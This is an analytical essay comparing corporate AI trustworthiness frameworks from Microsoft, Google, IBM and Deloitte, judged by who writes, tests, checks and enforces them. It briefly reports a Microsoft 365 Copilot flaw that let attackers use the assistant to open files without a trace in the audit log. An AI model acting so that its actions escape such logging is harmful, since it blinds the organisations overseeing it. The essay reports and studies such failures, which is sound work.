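# Who Defines Trustworthy AI: Company Frameworks and Standards Bodies Compared

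## What trustworthiness frameworks are and how they bind

A trustworthiness framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a document that lists the qualities an AI system should have before anyone relies on it, sometimes with rules for achieving them. Fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability appear on most of these lists. Companies that sell AI, or advice on AI, publish vendor frameworks. Other frameworks come from standards bodies, which write technical standards by a set procedure. Two of the best-known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, has a similar role, and the European Union has put its own version into law.

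Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, could not find the origin of the phrase "trustworthy AI" but links its popularity to December 2018, when a European Commission expert group published draft ethics guidelines under that name. Organisations still differ on what it covers. Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, surveyed the frameworks of NIST, UNESCO, the engineering association IEEE and the OECD and found no common definition. UNESCO's, for instance, focuses more on human rights and education, and IEEE's more on engineering.

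Frameworks can use the same term with different consequences. Microsoft lists transparency among its AI principles, and NIST pairs it with accountability as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires it of high-risk systems, which are used for purposes such as hiring and face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. If a Microsoft product is opaque, Microsoft decides what its principle requires and how to respond, unless a contract or a law against deceptive claims lets someone else decide. NIST's framework is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that sells an opaque one in the EU risks a fine.

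### From principle to legal duty

A commitment can be made at any of five levels. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the lowest level is a principle, such as the vendor's statement that its systems should be transparent. A requirement turns this into an instruction that someone can follow or fail to follow, for example that the product team must record what data the tool learned from and how often it errs for men and for women. A test adds a method and a pass mark, so that two reviewers with the same tool and data should reach the same verdict. A certificate is an outside body's written statement that the tool or the company meets a standard. The highest level is a legal duty, which an authority or a court can enforce even if the vendor never agreed to it.

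Practice does not always follow this order. A law can require "appropriate" transparency before anyone has agreed on how to test for it. A certificate may not cover what the buyer cares about. For example, a management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, so a company can hold the certificate while one of its products performs badly. A principle can also become binding directly if a customer writes it into a contract.

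How strongly a framework binds a company also depends on who checks compliance. In a self-declaration, the vendor checks its own work and announces the result. A customer has a motive to find faults, but only those that hurt the customer. An employer, for example, may be satisfied with a fast, cheap tool for ranking applicants even if it treats them unfairly. An independent audit is done by a third party with no stake in the sale, but the company being audited usually pays for it and can often choose the auditor and narrow the scope. Accreditation, the official recognition that a certifier is competent, exists partly to limit that problem.

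Legal force doesn't determine who checks compliance. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis notes that high-risk systems under the AI Act go through a mix of self-assessment and third-party assessment, and doubts that profit-seeking companies will apply vague values strictly to themselves.

### Accountability and the four questions

Most lists of trustworthy qualities include accountability, although it is a relation between people or organisations and software cannot have it alone. Most writers on AI borrow their definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 public administration article by Bovens about the EU's own institutions. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. Under this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions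 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because transparency does not by itself mean that any particular forum scrutinizes the information. Consulting the public beforehand doesn't qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Consequences must also be possible, which for Bovens distinguishes being held to account from merely volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still be effective, and an audit office can rely on parliament to apply pressure.

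These terms apply fairly directly to AI. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) includes developers, manufacturers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) among the actors, lists courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums, and gives a fine as the example of a consequence. *Accountability Capture* (2025) adds that forums can be internal as well as external, and that a company's code of conduct is one source of internal demands. A review board inside a company can be a real forum for the engineers, whose product it may be able to stop, but it is a much weaker forum for the company itself if the executives it would have to judge also appoint and fund it.

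The people a system harms are often neither the actor nor the forum. A rejected job applicant, for example, did not build the hiring tool and cannot require the vendor to explain it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore proposes adding the public as a third party to the relationship. The public's demands often reach the actor and the forum through the courts.

Four questions make it possible to compare frameworks that otherwise have little in common:

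1. Who wrote the framework?
2. What in it can anyone test?
3. Who checks?
4. What follows a breach?

The third and fourth questions cover the forum and the consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability. The second is whether the forum would have anything definite to judge. The first lies outside his definition, and the case for including it comes from Green (2021), who argues that the real conflict in technology ethics is over what "ethics" entails and "who gets to define it". A company that writes its own test can be fully accountable for passing it even if the test omits what its critics worry about.

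### Why a trust label can mislead

The seller of an AI system usually knows more about its quality than the buyer does. Economists have studied this situation since George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for that year's economics prize, explains that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay no more than the average value of what is on offer. If half the hiring tools on the market are sound, and a buyer would pay 100 for a sound one and 40 for an unsound one, buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 70. A maker who needs 80 for a sound tool then withdraws, leaving the unsound tools on the market.

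A label could rescue such a market, but only if good sellers can earn it at a lower cost than bad ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this for education. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive workers half as much. The less productive workers will not get the education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and the more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Education then sorts the workers perfectly, even though in the model it does not make them more productive. If the cost were the same for both groups, education would not sort them, because they would all face the same choice and make the same decision.

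A careless vendor can publish a page of AI principles for about the same price as a careful vendor, so the buyer learns almost nothing from its existence. A demanding audit tells the two apart better because the careful vendor already has the records, while the careless one must create them, repair the product or risk failing. *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, uses the example of a warranty, which costs less to offer on good products than on bad ones. Liability for a broken promise should work in much the same way, because the threat of consequences makes the promise expensive for a seller who cannot keep it. That is a reason to care about the fourth question even if nobody ever pays a fine.

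Two complications from Spence apply here. First, a signal may be informative about one ability and useless for another. A certificate that is easy to get for firms with orderly paperwork identifies those firms, but doesn't show whether their systems treat applicants fairly. Second, Spence was modelling sellers who come to market too rarely to build a reputation. Large software companies sell to the same customers year after year and could lose future business over a false claim, so even a promise that is easy to make has some weight. But this only works if customers discover that the claim was false. Unlike Spence's employer, who eventually learns what a worker can do, an employer who buys a ranking tool may never learn about the good applicants the tool rejected.

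Signalling theory deals with what outsiders can infer, while the sociology of organisations helps explain how a label can mislead without anyone inside the company lying. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many formal structures because their surroundings expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Day-to-day work follows other demands. An organisation can avoid conflict between the two by letting its practices diverge from its formal structures and checking less closely whether they match, which is known as decoupling. For example, a company might appoint a responsible-AI officer in good faith and publish a sincere policy, but ship products on a schedule that leaves no time for the review the policy describes.

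Trustwashing occurs when the language or symbols of trustworthiness win trust that the practice does not justify. The word is modelled on greenwashing, its environmental equivalent.

### The dispute over ethics washing

Critics of the technology industry mostly use two older terms, "ethics washing" and "machinewashing", and add the political charge that voluntary principles hold off binding rules. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'". His example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He criticised the European Commission almost as strongly, asking why, if it meant to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights,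 it did not call for those rights to be implemented, when guidelines gave nobody a legal remedy.

Wagner did not reject ethical frameworks as such, and offered six minimum criteria for taking one seriously:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
- external, independent oversight
- transparent decision procedures
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for the selection
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
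- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict

The list is useful, but none of its six items requires that a breach have consequences. A framework could therefore satisfy all six and still fall short of accountability as Bovens defines it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the 52-member expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the final text lukewarm and "deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on its subject. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that corporations cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

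The term "machinewashing" comes from *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, in which Obradovich, Powers and colleagues describe publicity that creates an illusion of change "without the verifiable reality". They wrote it shortly after Google had posted seven AI principles and SAP had set up an ethics panel. In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, Seele and Schultz (2022) define machinewashing as a strategy of misleading behaviour about ethical AI, which may extend to covert lobbying against stricter rules. They list "trustworthy AI" alongside "eco-friendly" as a vague claim, and warn that AI certificates without adequate control carry the same risk as eco-labels. They also think machinewashing is harder to detect than greenwashing because the harms are less visible than an oil spill, outsiders cannot inspect the systems, and a software update can change a product overnight.

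Seele and Schultz argue by analogy and from published accusations that principles delay law, but they leave it to future research whether machinewashing really distracts society from pressing for regulation. Later events in Europe weaken the simplest version of this argument, since the Commission's 2019 guidelines preceded a binding Act and supplied some of its vocabulary. Metzinger could still reply that a stricter law might have come sooner, though nobody can observe that alternative.

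Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but argues that its critics have slid into "ethics bashing", which treats all talk of ethics as a cover story and reduces moral philosophy to ethics boards and self-governance schemes. She defends moral philosophy as a way to examine competing policies, including whether a company should govern itself at all. But in a passage that Seele and Schultz quote, she also calls internal ethics committees inadequate for serious misconduct because they depend on management's approval and money. Her argument does rule out dismissing a framework merely because a company wrote it or because it uses the word "ethics".

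### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" itself. Metzinger called it "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman traces the objection to a distinction between trust and reliance. You may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when a car breaks down. On this view, trust involves a moral expectation, such as goodwill or a commitment to do what the other person counts on, that a machine cannot meet.

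Mark Ryan, whose argument Freiman summarises, tests the phrase "trustworthy AI" against three accounts of trust. AI cannot act from goodwill, as the affective account requires, or bear moral responsibility, as the normative account requires. The rational account requires only a prediction that the system will perform, which Ryan says is reliance rather than trust. He prefers the term "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson argues more practically that software companies can answer for their software as carmakers do for their cars, and that where people can trace responsibility to humans, they have no reason to trust the AI.

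Braun, Bleher and Hummel defend the phrase, replying that people speak sensibly of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. They seem to be right about ordinary language, and Freiman himself expects people to keep using the term whatever philosophers recommend. In any case, most frameworks need "trustworthiness" to mean only the qualities of a system that would justify relying on it.

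The second part of the objection is that treating the system as the thing that earns or loses trust draws attention away from whoever built, sold or deployed it. Changing the vocabulary would not fix this. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel sees it as a break with earlier digital policy. Privacy lawyers spoke of trust in companies, which have legal identities and can owe duties, whereas AI policy attaches trust to the product. Audits and benchmarks then measure the product's performance but reveal little about the firm's power or incentives. Bareis finds a related problem in the EU's AI texts, which do not define trust, so a system counts as trustworthy more or less because it has been through the EU's procedure. A rejected job applicant gains little from learning that a hiring tool passed a trustworthiness test if nobody can tell her whether the vendor, the employer or the certifier must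 answer for the result.

### Two hypotheses about vendor frameworks

Vendor frameworks might clarify accountability. Laws and international principles tend to be vague, but a company that knows its own products can turn "transparency" into a named document, a deadline and a responsible manager. Customers, regulators and courts then have something definite to hold the company to. If so, the frameworks should contain requirements that an outsider can test and become stricter, or at least more precise, over time. There should also be cases in which someone has cited a company's own statements to hold it to account.

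Frameworks might also dilute it, because each new one adds another definition and a company can adopt whichever fits what it already does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this ethics shopping. Evidence for it would be requirements that only the author can interpret, commitments that can be dropped in a revision without explanation, and breaches that have no consequences. The same document could have both effects if it gives a company's engineers clear instructions but leaves the people affected by their work with no one to complain to.

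## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft offers the strongest case that a vendor framework can clarify accountability, because it turned its principles into detailed instructions for its engineers and published them. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company first drafted AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each takes one sentence to state. In Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the fairness principle is that "AI systems should treat all people fairly". An engineer building a tool to rank job applicants learns very little from that sentence. Google's and IBM's principles are about as general.

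The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for applying the principles. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 but concluded that it was vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft explains in a reference guide that more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version. The company released it to the public in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022).

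The 2022 Standard has 17 goals: five for accountability, three each for transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two for privacy and security, and one for inclusiveness. When it announced the Standard, Microsoft (2022) described the goals as concrete outcomes and the requirements under them as steps that product teams must take. Many of the requirements come with suggested tools. Fourteen goals have numbered requirements, but the three for privacy, security and inclusiveness are one sentence each and refer the reader to other Microsoft policies, which the Standard does not reproduce.

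### One fairness goal, level by level

Fairness goal F2 covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. A tool that ranks job applicants would fall under it.

| Level | What it means for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Principle | AI systems should treat all people fairly |
| Goal | The design minimises differences in outcomes between demographic groups |
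| Requirement | The team sets a maximum difference between the groups' selection rates and tests the tool against it |
| Evidence | An impact assessment that names the groups, a test plan, the target, the results and an explanation of any remaining difference |
| Approval | Internal reviewers approve the impact assessment before development starts |

F2 has nine requirements. The team first identifies the groups that the tool might disadvantage, including combinations such as older women. If its data doesn't represent these groups, the team collects more. It then chooses its metrics and test data, sets the "target maximum difference" between groups and runs the test. To shrink the differences, it reassesses the design, including the training data and the algorithm, and consults a lawyer about the trade-offs. It must record any "justifiable factors" behind the differences that remain, keep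 the results, and tell customers about both the differences and the factors.

Suppose the tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, an absolute difference of five percentage points and a relative difference of 25%. The Standard lets each team choose either measure and set its own limit. The same tool would therefore pass under an absolute limit of six points but fail under a relative limit of 10%. F2 doesn't prohibit a team from releasing a product that fails. It requires teams to measure and disclose unequal outcomes, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular degree of equality.

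It is also unclear who must approve the remaining difference. The reviewers give their first approval before anyone has measured it, although they see the impact assessment again before each new release stage. Each part of the company identifies its own reviewers, and the public text gives no job titles. For human oversight, by contrast, a team that misses its release criteria must agree on a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap. F2 mentions only the lawyer at that point. Teams must consult the reviewers about a missed fairness target only under the rules for monitoring a product already in use.

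### What an outsider could test

Outsiders can check whether Microsoft meets requirements that call for a public document or a visible feature. If Microsoft offers the ranking tool to customers as a platform service, it must publish a Transparency Note describing the system's capabilities, limitations and evidence of accuracy. Anyone can see whether the note exists, whether it mentions differences between groups, and whether an image generator labels its pictures as AI-made. If evidence shows that a product does not work for a use Microsoft has advertised, the company must either withdraw the claim and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

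Someone with access to the company's files could test many of the other requirements. This is a large improvement on the principle, because an auditor needs no opinion on what fairness requires to check whether the team named the groups, set a target and kept the results.

The remaining requirements depend on Microsoft's own judgement. Product teams define their own "acceptable" error rates, data management must be "appropriate", and people affected by a decision must be able to interpret the system's output "reasonably well". F2 sets out how to construct a test, but the team chooses the pass mark and does not have to publish it. A researcher who tested the ranking tool independently and found the five-point difference therefore could not show that Microsoft had broken its Standard.

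### Reviews inside the company

Every AI system needs an impact assessment, a form on which the team records the system's intended uses and its likely effects on people, organisations and society. The team fills it in early and updates it at least once a year, when adding a new use, and before each release stage.

The form also includes questions that identify "Sensitive Uses", which go to a central team, the Office of Responsible AI. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A hiring tool would probably meet the first criterion. Another category, "Restricted Uses", has its own rules, and Microsoft expanded it to cover the practices that the EU AI Act bans.

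These reviews can change a product. Microsoft gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that the model would mention findings that were not in the report. They required the feature to be off by default, and the radiologist must review and approve a draft before it can enter a patient's record. Companies that share a public principle of "reliability" would probably not all have chosen the same safeguards.

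Before Microsoft releases a generative AI product, which produces text, images or other content, experts from across the company also review the team's plan for managing risks. Microsoft has since automated part of the process. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees now answer a small set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says it added quality controls at the same time. These controls matter because a team that answers a question wrongly could face fewer requirements than it should.

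A Responsible AI Council oversees the programme and meets every quarter under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, who are responsible for compliance in their own groups. A committee of the board receives regular reports. The council can hold engineers to account more easily than it can hold the company to account, because its members run the businesses that the rules slow down.

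### What the transparency reports count

Microsoft has published three annual reports on this programme. The latest two give these figures:

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI reviews | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use reviews | No total for 2024; 77% involved generative AI | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026; over 1,900 since 2019 |
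| Operations by the AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |

The programme is clearly busy, with about a quarter of all Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 arriving in the latest 12-month period. But neither report's account of the reviews gives the number of products that reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back, so the figures don't show how strict the reviews are. The reports also don't estimate how many products should have gone to review but didn't, and they give no separate figures for either kind of review in the first half of 2025.

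The case studies partly make up for this. For example, Microsoft found that a version of Phi-4, its family of small language models, with speech input inferred sensitive attributes from users' voices, such as personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. Other researchers could try to reproduce such a specific result. Still, the case studies of Phi, Copilot and Smart Impression all describe products that Microsoft went on to release, so they reveal little about what it would refuse to release.

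Microsoft also decides what counts as a problem. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. Using its own severity scale, it classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4% as "not a safety harm". Many of these decisions may be right, since researchers often report odd but harmless behaviour, but nobody can check them from the published percentages. The 2025 report's claim that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and none came from a malfunction also depends on what Microsoft treats as an incident.

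### A withdrawn feature and an incomplete log

The clearest public effect of the 2022 Standard was on face recognition. *Ethical AI 2.0* reports that Microsoft's cloud service stopped estimating people's emotions, age and gender from images of their faces, and that new customers had to apply for access to face recognition and text-to-speech. Microsoft's *Understand considerations for responsible AI* also links the new access policy to the June 2022 update. Existing customers could still use the withdrawn features on people until June 2023. Even so, Microsoft gave up something it was already selling, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, which counts against seeing the Standard as pure ethics washing.

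The reviews did not prevent a later failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs. Companies that use these programs rely on a central audit log to see who has opened which files, including confidential ones such as personnel files. External researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to access files without leaving a record in the log.

Microsoft reports that a separate logging system had captured the activity. The company analysed over 90 million security logs, found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation, and fixed the fault. It presents the episode as a test of its ability to respond. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Microsoft chose to include the case in its report, but it gives no date for the flaw and no number of affected customers, and it doesn't mention whether it told them. Customers could not have made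 the same check, because the log available to them was the one with the missing entries.

According to the 2025 report, Copilot passed all required privacy and security reviews before its first deployment and before each later release. Outsiders still found the flaw, in an area that the 2022 Standard addresses only with a one-sentence reference to the company's security policy.

### Author, checker and forum

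Microsoft employees wrote the Standard and review products against it, and the company's executives judge the results. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft also worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and attack testing, and with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in areas such as biological and cyber weapons. It held workshops with outside experts to help shape the latest version of the Standard. These outsiders advise and test, but the 2026 report mentions no power for any of them to stop a release, so Wagner's demand for external, independent oversight remains unmet.

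The published Standard sets no penalty for breaking it. The usual response to a missed target is a redesign, an explanation or a plan to close the gap, and unresolved problems go to the Office of Responsible AI. The most serious consequence for a product is discontinuation, which is Microsoft's decision. The Standard treats a rejected applicant mainly as a "stakeholder" whom the team must consider. Teams must give the public a way to submit feedback, but the Standard doesn't require anyone to reply.

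Microsoft's enterprise contracts bind customers to a code of conduct that requires human oversight and other safeguards, and forbids harmful uses. The 2022 Standard, by contrast, comes "as-is", with a warning that its contents may change without notice. Its main value to outsiders is indirect. If a Transparency Note makes a specific false claim about a product, a customer or regulator can challenge it much more easily than a broken promise to be fair.

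### Faster rules and the 2026 version

Microsoft says it wrote its own rules because laws and norms had not caught up with AI and its engineers needed concrete guidance. The record supports this. The company added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on systems that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. Internal rules can also include detail that a law covering every industry could hardly match. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions.

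A company that can tighten its rules quickly can also loosen them quickly, so outsiders need to see the changes. Microsoft has become less open about such changes. Over the year to mid-2026, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the Standard. Microsoft described the result in its 2026 report, published at the start of September, but does not appear to have published the full text of the rebuilt Standard. *Change record* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, logged three modified sentences on the Standard's public page, where Microsoft had replaced the old transparency report with the new one and added a blog post.

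The current version has two chapters. One covers AI that Microsoft develops, with separate requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. The other, which is new, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys for its employees or customers, and it forbids deployment in the restricted categories. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) distinguishes core requirements, which always apply, from requirements for particular scenarios, which the company can update as risks change. One set of scenario requirements covers emotionally sensitive conversations and requires safeguards against users becoming emotionally entangled with a chatbot. The structure is sensible, but outsiders can no longer check whether the standard still includes the duty to set a target for differences between groups.

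That month, Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own MAI models, took a more open approach to a separate document, a code of conduct for those models. Its *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation on the code.

### Links to NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Microsoft connects its internal rules to three outside frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It arranges its work under that framework's four functions: govern (policies, training and oversight), map (identify risks), measure (test for them) and manage (reduce them). Microsoft also does its own review before release. Using NIST's terms gives customers a familiar vocabulary, but NIST does not verify that Microsoft's practice matches the framework.

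ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does involve outside review. Microsoft obtained certificates for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version in early 2025 after an independent assessment, and the 2026 list has nine entries, including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. The certificates cover how AI is managed, so they would not show whether a ranking tool treats women fairly. Microsoft also says it was a key contributor to developing the standard.

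The EU AI Act has had the most direct influence on Microsoft's rules. Before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find systems that might be affected and changed its customer contracts to prohibit social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. It also published the data summary and documentation expected for MAI-Image-1, which counts as a general-purpose model under the Act. The Sensitive Use review now gives an early indication that a product may belong to one of the Act's high-risk categories.

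Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority investigating Microsoft's ranking tool would judge it by the Act, regardless of the target the product team chose. The records that F2 requires could then be used as evidence for or against the company.

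## Google, IBM and Deloitte: frameworks revised and sold by their authors

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018 after its staff protested against Project Maven, a contract under which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned in May. Google published the principles in June. It also chose not to renew the contract, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the US privacy group EPIC.

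Google's *AI Principles* began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. A second part, headed "AI applications we will not pursue", ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights. The wording still allowed Google to go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the harm.

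On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of four exclusions. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) found all four in an Internet Archive copy of the page from 30 January. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the main replacement text, which appears in the third row below.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No mention |
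| Surveillance | Google will not pursue surveillance that violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technology whose purpose contravenes them | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with them |
| People affected by a system | Opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |

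An outsider could apply much of the 2018 list. Anyone who learned that Google was building a missile targeting system could see for themselves that it was a weapon. Under the 2025 text, Google decides whether its own oversight is "appropriate". The removal of the word "appeal" attracted much less attention than the removal of the weapons pledge, but it matters more to someone whom an AI system has turned down for a job.

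Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation in a blog post. According to Fortune (2025), they described a global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape and argued that democracies should lead. When the news agency AFP asked about the dropped promises, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, which did not mention them, according to Fortune (2025). EPIC objected that the new language was vague enough to permit military and surveillance work.

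Whether software companies in a democracy should supply its armed forces is open to debate, and Google's new answer may be right, but nobody outside the company had a right to be heard before it changed its answer or to get reasons afterwards. The principles were not a contract, and no regulator enforced them. A law against deceptive claims would have been little help, since a company that openly drops a promise before acting against it has not obviously deceived anyone. In 2018, employees had acted as a forum of sorts for holding the company to account, because they could embarrass Google and leave. Their influence depended on how many of them were angry, and Google could revise the principles without asking them.

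### IBM's pillars and products

IBM has a more direct commercial interest in its list, because it sells software for putting much of it into practice. IBM's five "pillars" of trust are explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. Its watsonx.governance software checks models for bias and declining accuracy, explains individual outputs and keeps a "factsheet" on each model.

That may narrow what the terms mean. Software can compare how often a hiring tool shortlists men and women, so fairness becomes a number on a dashboard. It cannot settle whether an employer should rank applicants by machine at all, and it cannot give rejected applicants someone to complain to. IBM has no pillar for either issue or for accountability, although it has an internal AI ethics board.

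IBM's pillars and its product, watsonx.governance, probably both grew out of what its laboratories already knew how to measure, so it would be too simple to credit the definition to the sales department. IBM's researchers had worked on these qualities for years and released much of the work as free, open-source toolkits before watsonx.governance went on sale in 2023. AI Fairness 360 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests whether an attacker can fool a model, came out in 2018, and AI Explainability 360 followed in 2019.

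The toolkits are IBM's best contribution to accountability. AI Fairness 360 contains more than 70 measures of fairness, which can give conflicting results. IBM's online demonstration of the toolkit treated a difference of up to ten percentage points between two groups' selection rates as fair, and a ratio below 0.8 as biased. The ranking tool from the Microsoft example, which shortlisted 20% of men and 15% of women, would pass on the difference of five points but fail on the ratio of 0.75. Anyone with the data can use the toolkit to see and challenge the choice of measure, which a one-line fairness principle leaves unstated. In 2020 IBM handed the main toolkits to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, so critics can test a system, including one of IBM's own, without buying anything from IBM.

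IBM's factsheets are closer to self-declaration. The researchers who proposed them in 2018 modelled them on a supplier's declaration of conformity.

### Deloitte's framework and an Australian refund

Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, sells advice under its Trustworthy AI framework. Its consultants use the framework to help clients set up controls and assess their AI systems. The current version has seven headings: transparent and explainable, fair and impartial, robust and reliable, private, safe and secure, responsible, and accountable.

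In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported.

A welfare academic found the errors, which Deloitte and its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had missed. The academic went to a journalist, whose questions prompted the department to demand an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day.

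Deloitte explained itself in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released under freedom of information law. The client had agreed to one use of generative AI, analysing computer code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The letter mentions no consent for this second use. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had been trained in responsible AI use, including the importance of checking output against source materials, and that reviewers had corrected some errors but missed others.

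Six weeks later, Deloitte Australia's chief executive gave a different account, accepting in an apology to the client that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two letters do not show whether staff completed the review but missed some errors, which would make it a weak control, or skipped it or cut it short, which would be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, or roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

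Neither letter mentions the Trustworthy AI framework. If the framework was meant to cover how Deloitte's own staff use chatbots, the firm broke it, and the framework did not specify what should happen next. If it covers only the systems that clients build, a client could easily have assumed otherwise. The firm's legal structure makes it even harder to rely on a global framework. Both letters include a notice that each national Deloitte firm is a separate legal entity, liable only for its own acts, and that the firms cannot make commitments to third parties on each other's behalf.

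The client held Deloitte to account through an ordinary government contract, under which it could demand an explanation and a corrected report. The Department of Finance also wanted information and was considering whether the affair was a "Significant Event" under the agreement. Deloitte denied that it was. The jobseekers whose penalties were the subject of the review had no part in this process.

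### Five vendor lists compared

The table also includes KPMG, another accounting and consulting firm, and Salesforce, which sells business software. It counts only each company's headings, because the text beneath them often mentions other qualities. Google's column uses its 2018 objectives, which the company replaced in 2025 with three broad headings on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

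| Quality | Google (2018) | IBM | Deloitte | KPMG | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Accountability | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Robustness or reliability | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Safety | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Security | | | Yes | Yes | |
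| Responsibility | | | Yes | | Yes |
| One list only | Social benefit, scientific excellence | | | Data integrity, sustainability | Empowerment, inclusiveness |
| Redress for people harmed | | | | | |

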